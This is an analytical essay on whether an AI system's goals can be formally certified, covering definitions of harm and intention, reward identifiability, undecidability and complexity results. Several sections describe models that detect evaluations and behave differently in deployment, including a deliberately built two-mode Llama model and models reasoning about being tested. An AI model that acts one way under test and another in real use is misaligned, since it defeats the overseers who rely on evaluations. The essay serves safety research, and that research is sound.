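"Caused" has a technical meaning here that lets the analyst hold some of the actual facts constant. Beckers and colleagues use the example of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before rebels would have killed everybody in it. The refugees would have died either way, so a simple test of whether the drone made things worse shows no harm. If the analyst holds constant the fact that the rebels did not kill them, the test shows that the drone harmed them, as most people would expect.

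The default separates harming people from failing to benefit them. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The two cases have the same causal structure and utilities and differ only in the default $d$.

Another of their examples shows how much the modeller has to supply. A self-driving car can't stop in time to avoid a stationary car, so it steers into the safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob. Suppose hitting the fence has a utility of 0.5, hitting the stationary car 0 and escaping unhurt 1, with a default of 1. Under their definition, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative in the model was to do nothing, which would have been worse. Bob objects that the car should have alerted him, since he could have swerved around the obstacle. If the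 model includes that option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. Beckers and colleagues claim only to clarify the argument, not to settle it, and that seems right. But a proof that a car never strictly harms its passengers would depend on which options the manufacturer chose to include in the model.

*Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends the definition to measure the amount of harm, as the gap between the actual utility and the lower of the default utility and the utility of the better outcome. Bob's injury counts as a harm of 0.5 if the default is 1, and as no harm if the default is 0.5. A rival definition in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) uses a default *action*. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows the guidelines takes the default action, and so could never harm a patient under this definition, even one who has a rare and terrible reaction to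 the drug. *Counterfactual harm* replies that the two accounts of strict harm are nearly the same, apart from a cut-off at the default utility and the choice of which default actions to compare. Both accounts depend on a default, so someone has to decide what is normal.

Once those choices are made, "the probability that the system harms anybody is at most $\delta$" is a legitimate formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition an appealing starting point but admit that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly". A limit on the probability of harm also constrains only the system's behaviour, not its motives.

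### Intention

Definitions of intention come closest to what the certifier wanted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone who does $a$ in order to affect an outcome $O$ would have no reason to do $a$ if $O$ were settled anyway. In the simplest case, an agent that does $a$ intends to affect $O$ if, for some alternative $a'$,

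$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid a] \le \mathbb{E}[u \mid a',\ O \text{ fixed as it would be under } a],$$

while without fixing $O$ the agent strictly prefers $a$. The averages use the agent's own probabilities, and $u$ is the agent's own utility. When several outcomes together provide the motive, the definition fixes them all at once and requires that no smaller group would be enough.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this definition to cover particular outcomes in particular circumstances. It also fixes a fault in the earlier definition, which allowed an agent to intend something it could not influence. For example, a recommendation program that earns a reward whenever the user keeps the app running could count as intending the user to fall asleep with the app on, even if it had no influence over whether the user fell asleep.

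Consider an assistant that writes accurate reports. A careful report costs it 2 units of effort and a careless one costs nothing. Careful reports leave readers well informed and win the reviewer's approval, and careless ones do neither. Would the assistant still write accurate reports if approval were assured whatever it wrote? Here are three assistants, each of which gets 10 units from the thing it cares about:

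| What it cares about, and what it believes | Careful | Careless | Careless, approval assured | Careless, readers informed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed readers | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Approval; believes the reviewer checks the report | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Approval; believes the reviewer asks the readers | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

All three write careful reports, because 8 is more than 0. If approval were assured, the first would still write careful reports, so it doesn't intend to win approval. The other two would write careless ones, because 10 is more than 8, so they do intend to win approval.

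The first two assistants differ only in their utilities. The second and third have the same utilities but different beliefs, and therefore different intentions. The third thinks that informing readers is the way to get approval, so it intends to inform them as a means. A certificate stating that an assistant "intends its readers to be well informed" would be true of both the first and the third, although the third would be willing to mislead its readers if it found another way to please the reviewer.

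Filling in the table requires the agent's utilities and beliefs, which the certifier was trying to find out. An engineer can read a BDI agent's goals and beliefs from its program. For a trained network, the definition gives an exact meaning to "it intends to inform people" but doesn't provide a way to tell whether that is true.

A certifier might not need the full table. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intends an outcome only if its causal graph has a path from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. So a certifier could rule out an intention to win approval, without any numbers, by showing that approval lies on no such path. But the graph has to represent what the agent itself believes and values, so someone would first have to find those beliefs and values inside the network.

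The choice of variables also affects what counts as intended. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a person diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it can kill five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person intended to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the person intended his death.

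Neither definition counts foreseen side effects as intended. Ward and colleagues give the case of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. An AI that foresees terrible harm and doesn't care could thus still be certified as never intending harm. The formula for BDI agents was stricter in this respect, because it forbade any plan that the agent believed would lead to harm.

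Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition that doesn't need the utilities. An observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the system then changes its policy. When the researchers told GPT-4 that a user might be having a heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical attention. They prove that this definition agrees with the original if the system maximises utility under every possible intervention and changes its policy only when doing so strictly increases utility. They think GPT-4 may come close to meeting these conditions, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models do.

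In one of Ward and colleagues' own tests, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. They suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. Telling the assistant that its reports will be approved has the same problem, since the assistant may not believe this or may treat it as a hint about what the reviewer wants. How to define a system's goal is a separate question from whether better experiments could reveal it.

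### Aligned with what?

The problems so far have come from the certifier's lack of information about the system. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that the target is also a problem, because human values do not define a single, static thing for a system to be aligned with. He draws on Gabriel's 2020 distinction between a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Suppose a manager tells an assistant to write a report that makes a merger look good. An assistant that follows instructions writes a one-sided report. One that looks after the manager's interests might warn that the report could lead to a lawsuit, and one that follows widely shared values might refuse to mislead the board. A system can have one of these properties without the others.

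Choosing one of the five doesn't end the disagreement, because people want different things. Großmann mentions work by Eckersley that uses impossibility results about voting to argue that no single objective can meet every reasonable demand. In a standard example, one person ranks three versions of a report A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can match all three majorities, because it would have to satisfy $R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A)$, which is impossible.

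Targets also change over time, and an AI system may contribute to the change. Großmann calls this performative target shift. If the specification refers to whatever people want at the time, a system can satisfy it by changing what they want, for example by getting readers used to flattering reports until they prefer them. A certifier could instead fix the target as what people want today, but that would hold the system to today's opinions for as long as it runs, and many people would be unhappy with a machine that still enforced the social norms of 1950.

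Großmann's conclusion that alignment is not well defined goes too far for formal purposes. Each of the candidates above is true or false of a modelled system once somebody has supplied the rewards, defaults or beliefs, and Großmann accepts that people can specify narrow targets explicitly. He also wants people to judge alignment against a target fixed in advance, because otherwise almost any bad result can later count as "unintended". A formal specification fixes such a target. His argument is much stronger against an unqualified claim that a system is aligned. An honest certificate would have to name whose values it used, of which kind, and as of what date.

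### Settling for less

Defenders of formal guarantees can reply that a certifier doesn't need to settle what people value. People with very different ideas of a good life agree that nobody should release a lethal virus. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with properties like this, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. They also discuss "conservative" conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. An assistant that may send only figures copied from an audited database will sometimes withhold a true and useful statement, but the certifier doesn't have to decide what counts as misleading. The safety of a whole system can also be easier to define than the correctness of its parts. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but a requirement that the car doesn't hit anybody is easier to state.

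Such limits also avoid some of the trouble with proxies. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system can satisfy a specification completely, so that the system gains nothing by optimizing further. The assistant with 10 hours to work would stop improving the presentation once it met the required standard. But this helps only if the specification is accurate. A developer who retrains a system until it passes will eventually find any policy that passes because of a mistake in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that specifications may have to be highly accurate when the system is good at planning.

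The other reply concerns the disagreement over values. Gabriel and Keeling, whose 2025 argument Großmann reports, accept that people's values differ and propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. It does, but that may still be progress, since societies have courts, elections and standards bodies whose decisions people accept without agreeing on values. A certifier could take the principles as given, as a building inspector does with the building code.

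Both replies are good, but neither shows that a system's goals can be certified. The proof that the DNA synthesiser will refuse to make the pathogen holds whether the order comes from a careless student or from an AI that wants to kill everybody. A fair process can settle which principles a system should follow, but not why it follows them. The system may aim at what the principles protect, or it may follow them because doing so currently gets it something else, like the assistant that informs its readers for the sake of approval.

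## Why behaviour does not settle which goal a system has

Once a certifier has chosen a definition of a goal, they need to find out which goal a particular system has. The most plentiful evidence is the system's behaviour. A hidden quantity is identifiable if the available evidence would fix it uniquely, and often the evidence doesn't. If a customer pays £20 for a lamp and a vase, the total doesn't fix the price of either, and counting the money again won't help. Similarly, a system's behaviour depends on both its goal and how it pursues that goal.

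### One policy, three goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents an agent as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy, so the agent's policy is $\pi = p(R)$. The planner contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. The paper is about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but its argument applies equally well to people trying to infer a machine's goals from its behaviour. The argument assumes that the observer already knows the entire policy, which is a great advantage.

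Consider an assistant that always asks before it deletes a file, but never before it reads one.

| Situation | Action | $R$ | $-R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | Ask first | 1 | −1 |
| Deleting a file | Go ahead | 0 | 0 |
| Reading a file | Ask first | 0 | 0 |
| Reading a file | Go ahead | 1 | −1 |

At least three explanations fit what it does:

- Its reward function is $R$, and it picks the action with the highest score.
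- Its reward function is $-R$, so it would score better by deleting files without asking, but its planner is backwards and always picks the action with the lowest score.
- Its reward function gives 0 to everything, and it follows this policy out of fixed habit.

An observer can't tell these explanations apart by watching the assistant, because they predict the same action every time. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, since some possible planner ignores the reward and produces that policy. The difference would matter if somebody repaired the backwards planner, because that assistant would then start deleting files without asking.

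Ordinary uncertainty about an agent's beliefs can have the same effect as a backwards planner. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Instead of folding, she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. Perhaps she wants Bob's money and has worked out from the cards that he probably has the weaker hand. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confident play that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but her beliefs also differ, so she calls either way.

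In practice, an observer could watch Alice play other hands, including some where she knows what Bob has, but would then be relying on a lot of prior knowledge about how people think. Watching an agent in more environments removes some ambiguities if the agent is known to plan perfectly. This ambiguity remains because the observer doesn't know how well the agent plans.

### Does simplicity help?

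Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle which goal a system has. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward function. Given any explanation that fits, a program can run the planner on the reward function to get the policy, and a few more lines can turn the policy into any of the three explanations above, such as "follow this policy whatever the reward". If the shortest explanation takes 1,000,000 bits and the extra lines take 100, each of the three takes at most 1,000,100 bits. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also changes the length very little, so a goal and its opposite are about equally simple.

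Armstrong and Mindermann point out some of this result's limits. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the correct explanation could be the single symbol 0. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations like reversing a sign are short, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

Their argument also depends on a conjecture that the correct explanation of human behaviour is much longer than the shortest one. In support, they argue that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that thousands of years of effort haven't produced a simple theory. These points suggest that the correct explanation is complicated, but it might still be the shortest one, because human behaviour is complicated too. Similarly, one could replace the laws of nature with a single law stating that exactly this history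 happens, but few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason.

A small difference in length can still mean a large difference in plausibility. The usual formal version of Occam's razor halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit, so a gap of ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. But the theorem about reversed signs limits the size of the gap without showing which explanation is shorter, so simplicity might favour the correct goal or its opposite. The paper doesn't show that simplicity would fail in practice, but nobody has the guarantee of success that a certifier would need for a proof.

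Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think people often agree about each other's motives because people share such assumptions. In a certificate, these would be among the assumptions of the proof.

Another option is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is *below* a half. Anyone who reads the programs can see which Alice wants the money. But this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, and the variables in a trained network have no labels.

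### When the system plans well

Suppose the certifier assumes that the system is good at maximising some reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how ambiguous that function remains even with unlimited data of various kinds. Two kinds of change to a reward function are particularly hard to detect.

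Potential shaping changes a system's reward without changing which behaviour is optimal. It assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state. For example, ignoring the discount, if an assistant gains 5 points for opening a file and loses 5 for closing it, the added reward gives it no reason to change its behaviour.

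Two reward functions can also differ by redistribution, which means they give different rewards for an action's possible outcomes but the same average. Suppose that when the assistant sends a report, the reader approves it or queries it with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point in either case. Another gives 10 points for approval and −8 for a query. Both average 1 point per report, so they lead to the same choices.

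| What the observer sees, without limit | What can still vary in the reward function |
|---|---|
| Every action that is best in each state | Anything that leaves the best actions unchanged |
| A policy that picks better actions more often, by a known formula | Shaping and redistribution |
| Sample runs of that policy | The same, plus rewards for anything the system can never reach |
| Error-free comparisons between pieces of runs | At least the scale, and the rewards for impossible events |
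| Comparisons with errors that follow a known formula | Only the rewards for impossible events |

An observer learns more from comparisons with errors than from perfect ones, because people who err in this way make more mistakes when two options are close in value. The observer can therefore use the frequency of mistakes to infer how far apart the options are. Perfect comparisons give only the order of the options, and two reward functions can give the same order but rank policies that involve chance differently, as in the earlier example of the vague report.

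Much of this ambiguity is harmless. If the same actions are optimal under every reward function that fits the data, nobody needs to know which one is correct. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study are enough to work out the best policy, as long as the environment stays the same.

The problem is much worse if the environment changes. Suppose the assistant gets new readers who approve only 10% of reports, and not sending a report is worth 0. The reward function that gives 1 point either way still favours sending. The other reward function now gives sending an average of $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times (-8) = -6.2$, so an assistant with it would stop sending reports. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the probabilities of what happens after an action differ between the old and new environments, then for any value one chooses, some reward function fits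 all the old data and gives the action that average value in the new environment. The theorem wouldn't hold if the reward depended only on the state and the action, and not on what happens next. But people do care about the results of actions, so a certifier can't easily rule out rewards that depend on them.

Data from several environments can narrow the range of goals a system might have, but all these results assume that whatever produces the data follows the stated formula exactly. If the certifier doesn't know how the system plans, the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann described applies again.

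### Systems that recognise tests

A real certifier has data from only a finite number of tests, and the system may be able to detect that it is being tested. The preprint *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this case. In its setup, a hypothesis about a system specifies what the system would do in every possible interaction, and the system can observe a signal that correlates with testing, such as the format of a prompt.

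The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions, that the system's behaviour may depend on the signal, and that two hypotheses agree on all the tested interactions but differ on others. Under these assumptions, the tests can't distinguish the two hypotheses. Both assign the same probability as each other to any given tested interaction, and therefore to any given set of test results. Passing the tests therefore shows only that the system has one of the policies that would pass them.

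Assuming that two such hypotheses exist is enough to reach this conclusion, even if the system can't recognise tests. But recognition makes the problem worse in practice. If a system can't recognise tests, and the tests are a fair sample of the situations it will meet later, a certifier can estimate statistically how often the system will fail. If it can recognise them, the certifier may learn nothing about its behaviour elsewhere by running more tests of the same kind. The theorem is also about untested behaviour, so it applies to goals only where different goals would lead to different untested behaviour.

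A simulation in the preprint shows how large the difference can be. Two agents cross a grid containing deadly lava. One always avoids the lava. The other takes a safe path where it sees plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut where it doesn't. Every test layout has guardrails, but only half of the later layouts do. In 100,000 test runs each, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other agent 0.008%. In the later layouts, the cautious agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other agent 48.4%.

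Santos-Grueiro also proves a more hopeful result. Let $V$ be the largest difference between the probability that the system acts in some way under test and the probability that it does so in real use. Let $I$ be the amount of information that the signal carries about which of the two it is in, measured in natural units and taking both as equally likely. Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

For example, if $I$ is 0.02, $V$ is at most 0.2, and if the system can't tell the difference, $V$ is 0. So making tests more realistic helps. But the signal has to include everything the system can see, and a real opportunity to do serious damage may be a clue unless the testers can imitate it convincingly. A certifier worried about rare disasters would also need $V$ to be far smaller than 0.2.

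To show that such a system can exist, Santos-Grueiro produced a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. On prompts it had not seen before, it always output a "refuse" label when the instructions explicitly signalled a test and a "comply" label when they explicitly signalled ordinary use. An evaluator who used only the explicit test signal would have seen only refusals. The labels stood in for real behaviour, so the model didn't produce anything harmful.

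When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model gave the correct label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. Santos-Grueiro takes this to mean that the model selected a different policy in about 84% of cases, but the counts don't support that. In two-thirds of the cases the model gave no valid label, and 959 of the 960 valid labels were "refuse". The model had learned to respond to particular wording, and it never switched to "comply" on a reworded test. The experiment shows that a model can have two modes while testers see only one. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that it does.

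There is better evidence that current models can recognise realistic tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger open-weight models are better at detecting tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model.

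Li and colleagues measured how well models can tell, when asked, whether they are being evaluated. Their results don't show whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer, but some earlier work they review suggests that models do both. In 2025, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for scheming and found that in up to a third of runs, the model reasoned about whether it was being evaluated. Several studies also found that altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its safety-relevant behaviour.

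A score of 0.89 still leaves plenty of mistakes, but a system wouldn't need to recognise every test if it misbehaved only when it was confident of being in real use. It could treat all the doubtful cases as tests.

### If every action were proved benign

A defender of formal methods can reply that these are problems with testing, and that a proof covers every case. They are right that if somebody proved a system's behaviour was benign on every possible input, it wouldn't matter whether its goal was $R$, $-R$ or nothing. The assistant with the backwards planner asks before deleting files, and its strange goal harms nobody, as long as nobody repairs the planner. A model with two modes is also harmless if both modes are benign.

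The number of possible inputs doesn't rule out such a proof. A vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about $10^{470}$ prompts of 100 pieces, too many to check one at a time. But the water-tank proof covered infinitely many runs without listing them, because somebody had defined exactly what counted as bad and described how each action would affect the water level.

For an open-ended system, nobody can do either of these things completely. Suppose a courier company asks an assistant for a customer's address. Whether sending it is benign depends on whether the request is genuine, what the customer agreed to, and perhaps a law passed after the system was built. The assistant may receive the same message both when it should send the address and when it shouldn't. So "benign on every input" is a claim about every situation in which each input might arrive, and proving it would require a model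 of those situations.

Certifiers ask about a system's goal so that they can predict what it will do in situations nobody has modelled. If an assistant's goal is to protect customers, for example, it will probably check an unfamiliar courier company even though nobody tested it on one. But certifiers have to infer the goal from behaviour in the situations available now. If they could prove how the system behaves in every situation, they wouldn't need to know its goal. If they have evidence from only some situations, several goals will fit that evidence and lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Behaviour alone therefore can't prove what a system's goal is in the cases where certifiers most need to know.

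Behaviour can still be good evidence of a system's goal. People often judge each other's motives correctly from behaviour, but they rely on assumptions about human nature. A certifier would have to find and defend similar assumptions about a trained network, or get evidence from inside it.

### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Some philosophers would object that this discussion treats a goal as something hidden behind the behaviour. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail from what he calls the intentional stance. Someone who adopts this stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly.

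Whether the predictions succeed is an objective fact, so this doesn't make goals a matter of opinion. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. In his example, a woman answers the phone, hears that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener can predict that a car will arrive within about an hour, with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision. Unless they think of the husband as wanting to get home with the wine, they miss a pattern that would hold even if the route changed in many ways. Certifiers hope to find such a pattern in an AI system.

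Dennett's view also gives a reason to dismiss some of the stranger explanations. He considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This theory correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everybody already knew that, and the theorist chose the beliefs and desires to fit it. A reward function that gives 1 point for whatever the assistant does has the same defect, since nobody can use it to predict anything without first knowing the policy.

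More serious rivals remain, such as the two explanations of Alice's call. Dennett thinks such rivals become rare as a system's behaviour becomes richer. A thermostat's mechanism could just as well control the water in a tank, so there is little reason to say its states are about heat. If it could also see people shivering, buy fuel and check the windows for draughts, hardly any other interpretation would fit. He accepts that two interpretations might still fit equally well, and thinks that in that case there need be no further fact about which is right. But his method assumes that the system is roughly rational, which is the sort of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer has to supply.

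On this view, certifying that a system has a benign goal would mean certifying that a benign interpretation predicts its behaviour well. The certificate would have to specify the range of situations and the number of exceptions allowed. Dennett stresses that the patterns are imperfect, and that in some cases there is no fact about exactly what a person wants. A formal specification, by contrast, needs a definite answer. It could require that the interpretation "it protects customers" correctly predict 99.9% of the assistant's choices, but the remaining 0.1% might be the times it sends addresses to thieves.

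Dennett's account also does not solve the problem of untested situations. Testers who saw only one mode of the Llama model would naturally interpret it as a model that refuses. The pattern they found would be real but incomplete, because the model can switch to the other mode, and they could discover this only by seeing what it does outside their tests.

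## What the undecidability and complexity theorems show

A proof that a system behaves benignly on every input would make its goal irrelevant, so a certifier might look for that proof instead. Several recent papers argue that such a proof is mathematically impossible. Most of them rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, and some claim much more than the theorem supports.

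### Rice's theorem

According to Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has the property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, so "never outputs a customer's address" is semantic and "has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

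The proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can answer this for all programs. If one could, it could be used to write a program $G$ that reads the text of any program and determines whether that program stops when given its own text. If the program stops, $G$ runs forever. Otherwise, $G$ stops. Given its own text, $G$ would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible.

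Now suppose an algorithm could tell, for every program, whether it ever opens a certain safe. Take any program $M$ and input $w$, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Simulate $M$ on $w$, without letting it touch the safe.
2. If the simulation stops, open the safe.

The new program leaves the safe shut if and only if $M$ never stops on $w$. The supposed algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. The same construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property, as long as step 2 runs a program that has the property if a program that loops forever and does nothing lacks it, and vice versa.

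Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this argument to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021). Their program runs an arbitrary program and then harms humans, so an algorithm that could always predict harm would solve the halting problem. They conclude that containing a superintelligence is also incomputable, because it would require predicting harm. The title overstates the result, because a machine can be contained without any prediction if it is never allowed to act. However, no algorithm can stop every harmful program and let every harmless one run. The proof also holds only for arbitrary programs, as Yampolskiy (2020) notes in *On Controllability of AI*.

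### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that decides a property for all programs, but not a proof about one particular program. The tank controller's proof took three lines, even though the controller may run forever. The theorem also allows a sound verifier that sometimes answers "unknown". For example, a verifier could search for a proof for an hour and certify the program only if it found one. It would always finish and never certify a bad program, and it would be useful if it succeeded on the programs people want to run.

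The theorem doesn't directly concern goals either. The assistant that asks before deleting files behaves identically whether its reward function is $R$, $-R$ or zero, so its reward function is not a semantic property. The proof can be adapted to goals that a program stores explicitly. A BDI program could simulate $M$ and, if the simulation stopped, adopt the intention to harm somebody. So if a BDI language can express any computation, no algorithm can determine for every program in that language whether it will ever adopt that intention. Engineers have still proved facts about the intentions of particular BDI agents.

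Some individual programs are hard to prove safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026, an unreviewed preprint) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that no such number exists. The program is therefore safe if and only if the conjecture is true. It passes a test of a million steps, but nobody can currently certify it.

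Pérez-Acle's main theorem is more general. A gatekeeper reads each program's code and needs a certificate, some finite evidence that a machine can check, before putting the program on a list of permitted or forbidden programs. The answers depend on the rule:

| Rule | Could certificates expose every violation? | Could certificates clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
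| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

If a program opens the safe, it does so after some number of steps, and that number is a certificate of the violation. If every program that never opens the safe also had a certificate, the gatekeeper could run a program while searching for its certificate. Either the program would open the safe or the search would succeed, so this would be an algorithm for deciding safety. Leaks are harder to expose because a report that has stopped looks the same as one that is merely slow, and a customer who has waited a year for an answer may still get one.

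It follows that for any fixed, sound system of certificates, some safe program has no certificate. One such program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so a sound system can't contain one. The program therefore searches forever and the safe stays shut. Anyone who knows that the system is sound can see that the program is safe, even though the system can't certify it. Pérez-Acle shows that a sound rulebook of $n$ bits always omits a compliant program of about $n$ bits.

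Few people would want to run a program like that. Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". The preprint's title is accurate because the theorem is about certifying *every* safe program.

The argument is closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms an algorithm can list, leaves some sentences neither provable nor refutable. In another unreviewed preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) infers that some truths about the safety of a general AI will have no proof. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the statement a certifier wants to prove is one of them. Incompleteness did not prevent the tank proof, for example, which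 used whole-number arithmetic.

### Finite systems

Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A deployed language model is finite, because its context (the amount of text it can take in at once) is bounded and it stores its numbers to a fixed precision. Agarwal (2026) acknowledges in the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment* that its undecidability result does not cover such models. A certifier could in principle run the network on every possible input and check each output. Whether the model ever produces a bad output is therefore decidable, provided a computer can recognise one.

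This helps very little in practice. A model with 100,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) and room for 1,000 of them has

$$(10^5)^{1000} = 10^{5000}$$

possible inputs of full length. A machine that checked $10^{30}$ inputs a second for ten billion years would get through fewer than $10^{48}$ of them. Many current models accept far more than 1,000 tokens.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues base a proposal on this kind of finiteness in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). They assume a judge, a computable function that approves or rejects each output given the input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will always satisfy the judge, so they propose building only systems that are guaranteed to halt. If such a network takes $L$-bit inputs, a certifier can check all $2^L$ of them.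 They acknowledge that this is intractable, and that a system that halts may still be misaligned.

Halting is not enough even to make the question decidable. Consider a program that takes a whole number $n$, simulates some other program $M$ for $n$ steps, and outputs something bad if $M$ has stopped by then. It halts on every input, but it is safe exactly if $M$ never stops. An algorithm that could check every program of this sort would solve the halting problem. Melo and colleagues' argument works because they also fix the length of the input, which their title leaves out. (The title of their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, was more cautious.)

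Melo and colleagues point out that an agent that calls a network in a loop may run forever, even though each call finishes. A limit on the number of steps solves this. They also suggest a utility function with a penalty that grows the longer the system runs, which they say mathematically guarantees that it eventually halts. But the guarantee applies only if the system maximises that utility function, and training doesn't ensure that it will.

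Pérez-Acle proves that if a rule covers only a program's first $T$ steps, a checker can always determine whether the program obeys it, but any checker that is always right must take nearly $T$ steps on some program. In the worst case, then, a checker can do little better than run the program and see whether it breaks the rule.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that Melo and colleagues secure a guarantee for only one finite system at a time. The objection uses Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. If the structures represent possible hardware configurations, no algorithm can list every safety property that holds across all of them. But a company that runs one system on known hardware doesn't need a certificate for all possible hardware. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the company does need one if the system can rewrite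 itself, but that is a separate problem. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the question is decidable for one fixed finite system at one moment, although solving it may take an impractical amount of time. The word "unverifiability" in the preprint's title covers both the impossible cases and the impractical ones.

### How hard the finite problem is

As with the tank, a certifier doesn't always have to check cases one at a time. Complexity theorists study whether a faster method always exists. They usually call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

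Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Großmann reports. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For an NP-complete problem, anybody can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most researchers think there isn't one. Here, a solution is an input for which the network violates the property.

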